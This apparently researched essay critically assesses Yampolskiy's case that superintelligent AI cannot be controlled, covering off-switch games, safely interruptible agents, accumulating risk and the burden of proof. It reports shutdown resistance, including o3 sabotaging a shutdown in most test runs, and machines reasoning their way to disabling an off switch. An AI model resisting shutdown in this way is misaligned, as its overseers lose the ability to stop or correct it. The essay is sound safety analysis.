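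For example, two copies of a delivery robot that are each rewarded for their own battery charge will compete for the only charger. They would not have this conflict if their reward depended on the total number of parcels they delivered. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that one copy might gain control in some circumstances, so the theorem rules out only guaranteed control. Its modest practical lesson is that developers who use copies of a model to supervise one another can't assume that copies with the same code have the same aims.

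### Would a machine let people switch it off?

Uninterruptibility is the claim that under certain conditions people can't stop a system. It needs its own argument, because people might be able to stop a system they can't steer. The usual argument is that a machine can't achieve its goal while it is off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark this entry as unproved and open, because some models support it and others don't.

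In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied machines that learn from rewards. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside, but its operator brings it in when it rains. Suppose a trip outside is worth 2, sorting is worth 1, and the operator interrupts 60% of trips, which then earn nothing. An average trip earns 0.8, less than sorting, so a robot trained on what actually happened will learn to avoid interruption by staying inside.

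Another method, Q-learning, bases the value of each situation on the best action available there, even if something else happened next. It gives a trip a value of 2, and the interruptions don't lower that value. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning behaves this way in the long run if it gets enough uninterrupted experience, and that developers can easily modify another common method to do the same. They left open whether this works for every method. In 2017 El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the idea to groups of learners, where each may also learn from interruptions of the others. The approach can still work if the learners can recognise interruptions and discard those experiences.

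The resulting robot acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It has no reason to disable the switch, but also no reason to keep it working.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) looked for a machine that would positively want people to have a switch. In their off-switch game, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a person who may stop it. It wants what the person wants, but isn't sure what that is. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that a person who has to judge it errs with probability *e*:

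| Machine's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

If the person never errs, deferring is worth 6, three times as much as acting. The machine defers only if *e* is below 0.4, which is also its own chance of being wrong if it acts. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine defers only to a person who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

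A machine that is 99% sure of its judgement will ignore anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. As it learns what people want, its reason to defer gets weaker. Yampolskiy includes this problem, called "updated deference", in a list of reasons for pessimism from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The problem is less worrying if the machine's confidence is justified, because people then get better results on average when the machine ignores them.

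The stakes matter as well. If a bad action is worth −1,000 instead of −10, acting at once is worth −394 on average. The machine will then defer to the person if the person errs less than about 1.5% of the time, and otherwise switch itself off, so it never acts without permission. This caution depends on the machine assigning enough probability to the disaster and correctly estimating how bad it would be.

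Ryan Carey's counterexamples, first published in 2017, show that programming errors in a machine's model of what people want can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. In the case with equal stakes, suppose the action has a 60% chance of being good, but a bug makes the machine 99% sure of it. The machine will ignore a person who errs one time in twenty, and get 2 on average instead of the 5.5 it would get by deferring. The off switch fails just when people need it, because the bug that makes the machine wrong also makes it too confident to defer. Carey recommended looking for designs that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified part of the system works correctly.

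Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the machine can learn what people want only from the person at the switch. If it could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide. Yampolskiy quotes this limitation and a complaint by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues (2017) that the original analysis made unrealistic assumptions about probabilities and human error. He doesn't mention that Wängberg and colleagues then removed those assumptions and calculated the machine's best choice for arbitrary beliefs.

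Current language models don't choose by calculating averages like these, so the game describes them only loosely. In 2025 Palisade Research gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7. The experiment shows that a model can resist interruption without anyone intending it to.

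All this work is about whether a machine would resist being turned off. A machine may want to resist but be unable to. It may also be hard to stop even if it doesn't want to resist, for example because a hospital depends on it. Yampolskiy reprints an old warning that people could come to rely so heavily on machines that turning them off would be suicidal.

### From the list to the conclusion

Most of Yampolskiy's evidence for uncontrollability comes from the other entries. Put briefly, the argument runs:

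1. To control a superintelligence, people would have to predict its actions, understand its reasons and verify that it is safe.
2. They can't do any of these perfectly.
3. So they can't control it perfectly.
4. A superintelligence that people can't control perfectly is unsafe.

In a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, Yampolskiy calls the entries on his list a toolbox. He accepts that any one of them may seem unimportant as long as the outcomes are good, but says that together they leave people "completely at the mercy" of AI systems.

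The first step resembles an established kind of proof in computer science. If solving one problem would also solve a second, and the second is unsolvable, then so is the first. The proof about containing a superintelligence uses this method by showing that a program that could check for harm could also solve the halting problem. To use it here, Yampolskiy would have to show that anybody who could control a superintelligence could also solve the halting problem or find a voting method that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. He doesn't attempt this. In the interview he correctly says that no voting system gives everyone what they want, but control doesn't always require one, since countries have kept control of their armies without it.

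Control also doesn't always require prediction or explanation. A hand brake stops a car even if the person pulling it doesn't know where the driver was going. Steering a system probably does require some ability to predict it and some idea of why it acts as it does. But the entries on prediction and explanation only concern perfect accuracy, so they don't rule out predicting and explaining a system well enough to steer it.

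The second step is easy to accept even though the arguments about prediction and explanation are incomplete. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue more simply that a proof about a physical machine always depends on assumptions about the physical world, whose axioms nobody knows. If perfect control requires a perfect guarantee, the third step follows. But by the same reasoning, people don't have perfect control of a lift or a bridge, so the argument needs its fourth step to reach a conclusion about superintelligence in particular.

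### No key opens every lock

One way to defend the fourth step is to claim that no superintelligence can be made safe. Yampolskiy makes this claim, writing that a safe design "doesn't exist", but the impossibility theorems don't imply it.

Results based on the halting problem show that every method of checking programs fails on some program. It doesn't follow that some program defeats every method, or that no program can be checked, just as the lack of a key that opens every lock doesn't mean that some lock has no key. David Wolpert's theorems about physical devices, which Yampolskiy also cites, include one of the same kind, that no general-purpose control device works perfectly in all situations. Another is that no two distinguishable devices can control each other, which still allows people to control a machine that doesn't control them.

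To get from these theorems to his conclusion, Yampolskiy would have to show that every superintelligence is a program whose safety cannot be checked. One objection is that developers write their own systems and needn't check arbitrary programs, but he thinks that in practice they will end up with an arbitrary one. A leading machine learning conference may draw 10,000 people, and its safety workshop about 100. He calculates that even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, there is at most a 9% chance that the first general AI will come from people who designed it to be safe.

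Conference attendance is a rough guide to who will build an AI system first. The argument is also about developers' choices, which laws or customers could change. It doesn't make Rice's theorem applicable, because a company that ignores safety still produces one particular program, which somebody may be able to check. Yampolskiy's worry that nobody will have designed the program to be easy to check is reasonable, but it isn't a theorem.

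He also argues that a general AI can go wrong in infinitely many ways, so developers can never test or repair them all. Developers could never finish testing cases one by one, but a single restriction can cover infinitely many cases, as when a speed limiter keeps a lorry below 90 km/h on every possible route. It is much less clear whether a short list of such restrictions could make a superintelligence safe, especially if it can find ways to remove them.

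Yampolskiy's strongest argument of this sort is that a mechanism that controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, so people would need a controlled superintelligence before they could build one. A chain of systems, each helping to control a slightly more capable one, might avoid this circularity. When the interviewer at the Future of Life Institute suggests this, Yampolskiy calls it a great proposal but replies that every extra step is another opportunity for error. If each of 20 steps independently has a 99% chance of working, the whole chain has only about an 82% chance of working.

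The premise is too general, though. An off switch isn't intelligent, and a simple program can check a proof that took great intelligence to find. Yampolskiy gives the example of babies, who get much more capable adults to look after them, though he adds that the babies aren't in control. He also quotes a more careful version by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who think control may be nearly impossible if the difference in intelligence is large and the system is trying to escape, but point out that people have the advantage of choosing its goals. On this view, control depends heavily on whether developers can train a system to have the goals they intend, and the difference in intelligence doesn't settle that.

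### Do small risks add up?

The best defence of the fourth step requires only a small risk that never goes away, not the claim that no superintelligence can be made safe. Yampolskiy proposes a "Fundamental Thesis of Security", according to which every security system eventually fails, even if it hasn't failed yet.

Suppose that each decision a system makes has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, and that it makes a billion decisions. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

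`1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 63%`

If each decision independently carries a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe after three billion decisions is about 95%. This is a serious argument because a busy system could make that many decisions quickly, and testing alone couldn't confirm that the risk was even that low. If the catastrophe is human extinction, people can't learn from it.

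The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every period. Suppose instead that it is 1% in the first period, ½% in the second, ¼% in the third, and keeps halving. Those numbers add up to 2%, and the chance of a catastrophe can't exceed their sum, so it stays below 2% however long people wait. There can therefore be some risk in every period without a catastrophe being inevitable.

The risk in each period has to fall fast enough, however. If it is 1% in the first period, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, a catastrophe will eventually happen with certainty (assuming the periods are independent). But it would take about 10⁴³ periods for the total chance to reach 63%. Even if each period lasted only a second, that is far longer than the universe has existed. The total risk over the next few centuries may matter more than whether a catastrophe is certain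 eventually. To keep that total below 1% for 300 years, a constant yearly risk has to be less than about one in 30,000.

The chance of failure also depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, causes a failure once in ten million decisions. The average risk per decision is again one in a billion. But the chance of any failure over a billion decisions is about 1% rather than 63%, because there is a 99% chance that the system has no flaw. If it does have the flaw, the expected number of failures is about a hundred. When many copies of one model make the decisions, this may be more accurate than assuming independence.

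In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that an impossibility proof would have to show that an AI can't keep modifying itself with "bounded low cumulative failure probability". The catalogued theorems don't show this. They rule out certainty, but not a 2% limit on the total risk.

Which of these patterns fits advanced AI is an empirical question. Aviation seems to fit the one in which the risk keeps halving. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, so the risk roughly halved every decade. Airlines achieved this partly by investigating crashes. AI developers can also learn from small failures and near misses, but each new generation of models differs from the last and may bring new risks. Yampolskiy predicts that AI failures will become more frequent and more serious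 as capabilities grow. If he is right, even the calculation that assumes a constant risk is too optimistic.

The aviation figures count only deaths on board. *Lenses of Control*, a post that develops Forrest Landry's argument, argues that engineers have mostly succeeded in preventing jet crashes but have put comparatively little effort into preventing the harm that air travel does to everybody else. A developer could likewise make an AI system steadily more reliable at its task while its wider effects got worse.

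### Errors that people correct and errors that spread

In *The Control Problem*, Ellen argues, following Landry, that a machine can detect, model and correct only part of its effects on the world, and that errors at each step multiply and can accumulate over time. This gives a reason to expect the total risk to grow.

Errors don't always accumulate. Suppose that 100 new faults appear in a factory every year, and that inspectors find and fix half of all existing faults at the end of each year. The number left after an inspection approaches 100 but never exceeds it, even though the inspectors never find everything. For the total to keep growing, there must be faults that the inspectors consistently miss.

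Landry's theory is that some changes in self-maintaining machinery will happen to help the changed parts survive and multiply, whatever the designers intended. A correction system removes the harmful changes it can detect, which leaves the undetectable ones to spread. If the number of copies of such a fault grew by 5% a year, there would be about 131 times as many after a century. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in a similar way, so the mechanism is plausible. Ellen's post reports Landry's estimate that this process would cause extinction throughout the ecosystem in less than 500 years, but gives no calculation for it.

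One commenter on *The Control Problem* objected that an aligned and powerful agent would steer events towards good outcomes instead of leaving them to selection. Ellen answered that no AI could do this, as the post had argued, because the outside world is too complex for any machine to measure and model completely. But the inspectors in the factory don't need complete knowledge either. Ellen's answer would be enough only if some dangerous changes remained undetectable however hard a capable system looked for them, and kept spreading faster than it could limit the damage. This claim is definite enough that somebody could try to prove it for a formal model. Ellen gives reasons to take it seriously but doesn't derive it.

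Ellen thinks uncontainability, meaning the lack of a statistical guarantee about the risk of extinction, is reason enough never to build such machinery. Uncontainability is easier to defend than Landry's claim that extinction is certain, because a guarantee can be lacking even if the risk is low. Someone who accepts uncontainability still has to decide how to act when the size of a risk is unknown.

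### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on those who think control is possible. He wants a proof from them, ideally one that describes how to build a controlled system. He says that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is at least theoretically possible would definitively disprove his findings.

This confuses the question of whether control is possible with the question of what people should do. Somebody who says that control is impossible needs an argument for it, and the absence of a proof that control is possible isn't one. But if a company wants to build a superintelligence, other people will bear much of the risk, so it is reasonable to ask the company for strong evidence of safety first. Regulators ask for such evidence with a new drug, and they can refuse to approve it without proving that it must be harmful. A person can therefore agree with Yampolskiy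 about the burden of proof, and even support a ban, without accepting that control is impossible.

The field's record gives pessimists some further support. After years of work, researchers have not agreed on a route to a solution, and Yampolskiy says that those who look more closely keep finding new problems without solutions. This "outside view" is a good reason to take impossibility seriously, but research on a young and fast-changing technology could look like this for a long time even if the problem does have a solution.

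Critics of the catalogues object that most of the listed proofs have premises too strong to have much bearing on real AI systems. That seems right about the results that require a checker to handle every program or a prediction to be perfect, but less so about the theorems on fair predictions, whose premises many real systems satisfy. Rejecting a proof because its premises are too strong also only removes a reason to think control is impossible, without giving any reason to think it is achievable.

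Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that although a 100% guarantee of safety is impossible, "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They point out that Wolpert's limits become less strict once his model includes uncertainty. But they don't prove that such a guarantee is possible for a superintelligence, and existing guarantees are no more reliable than the evidence for their assumptions. For example, the bound on regret for an agent with corrupted rewards holds only if somebody knows roughly how many states are corrupt.

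They then ask how much safety is enough, and compare the problem to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Yampolskiy gives two answers in the same paper. Early on he writes that for existential risks there is "no such thing as partial safety". By the end he says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this would be much better than doing nothing. The second answer is more convincing, because a design with a 2% chance of causing human extinction is far better than one with a 63% chance, even though neither is safe.

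His practical proposals fit the second answer too. He recommends more funding for safety research, a way to undo the decision to put an AI in charge, and collections of narrow systems instead of a single general one. He also thinks governments should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. A law that permitted only systems with a perfect proof of safety would amount to a permanent ban. If the law instead set a maximum risk, someone would have to estimate that risk and defend the assumptions behind the estimate.
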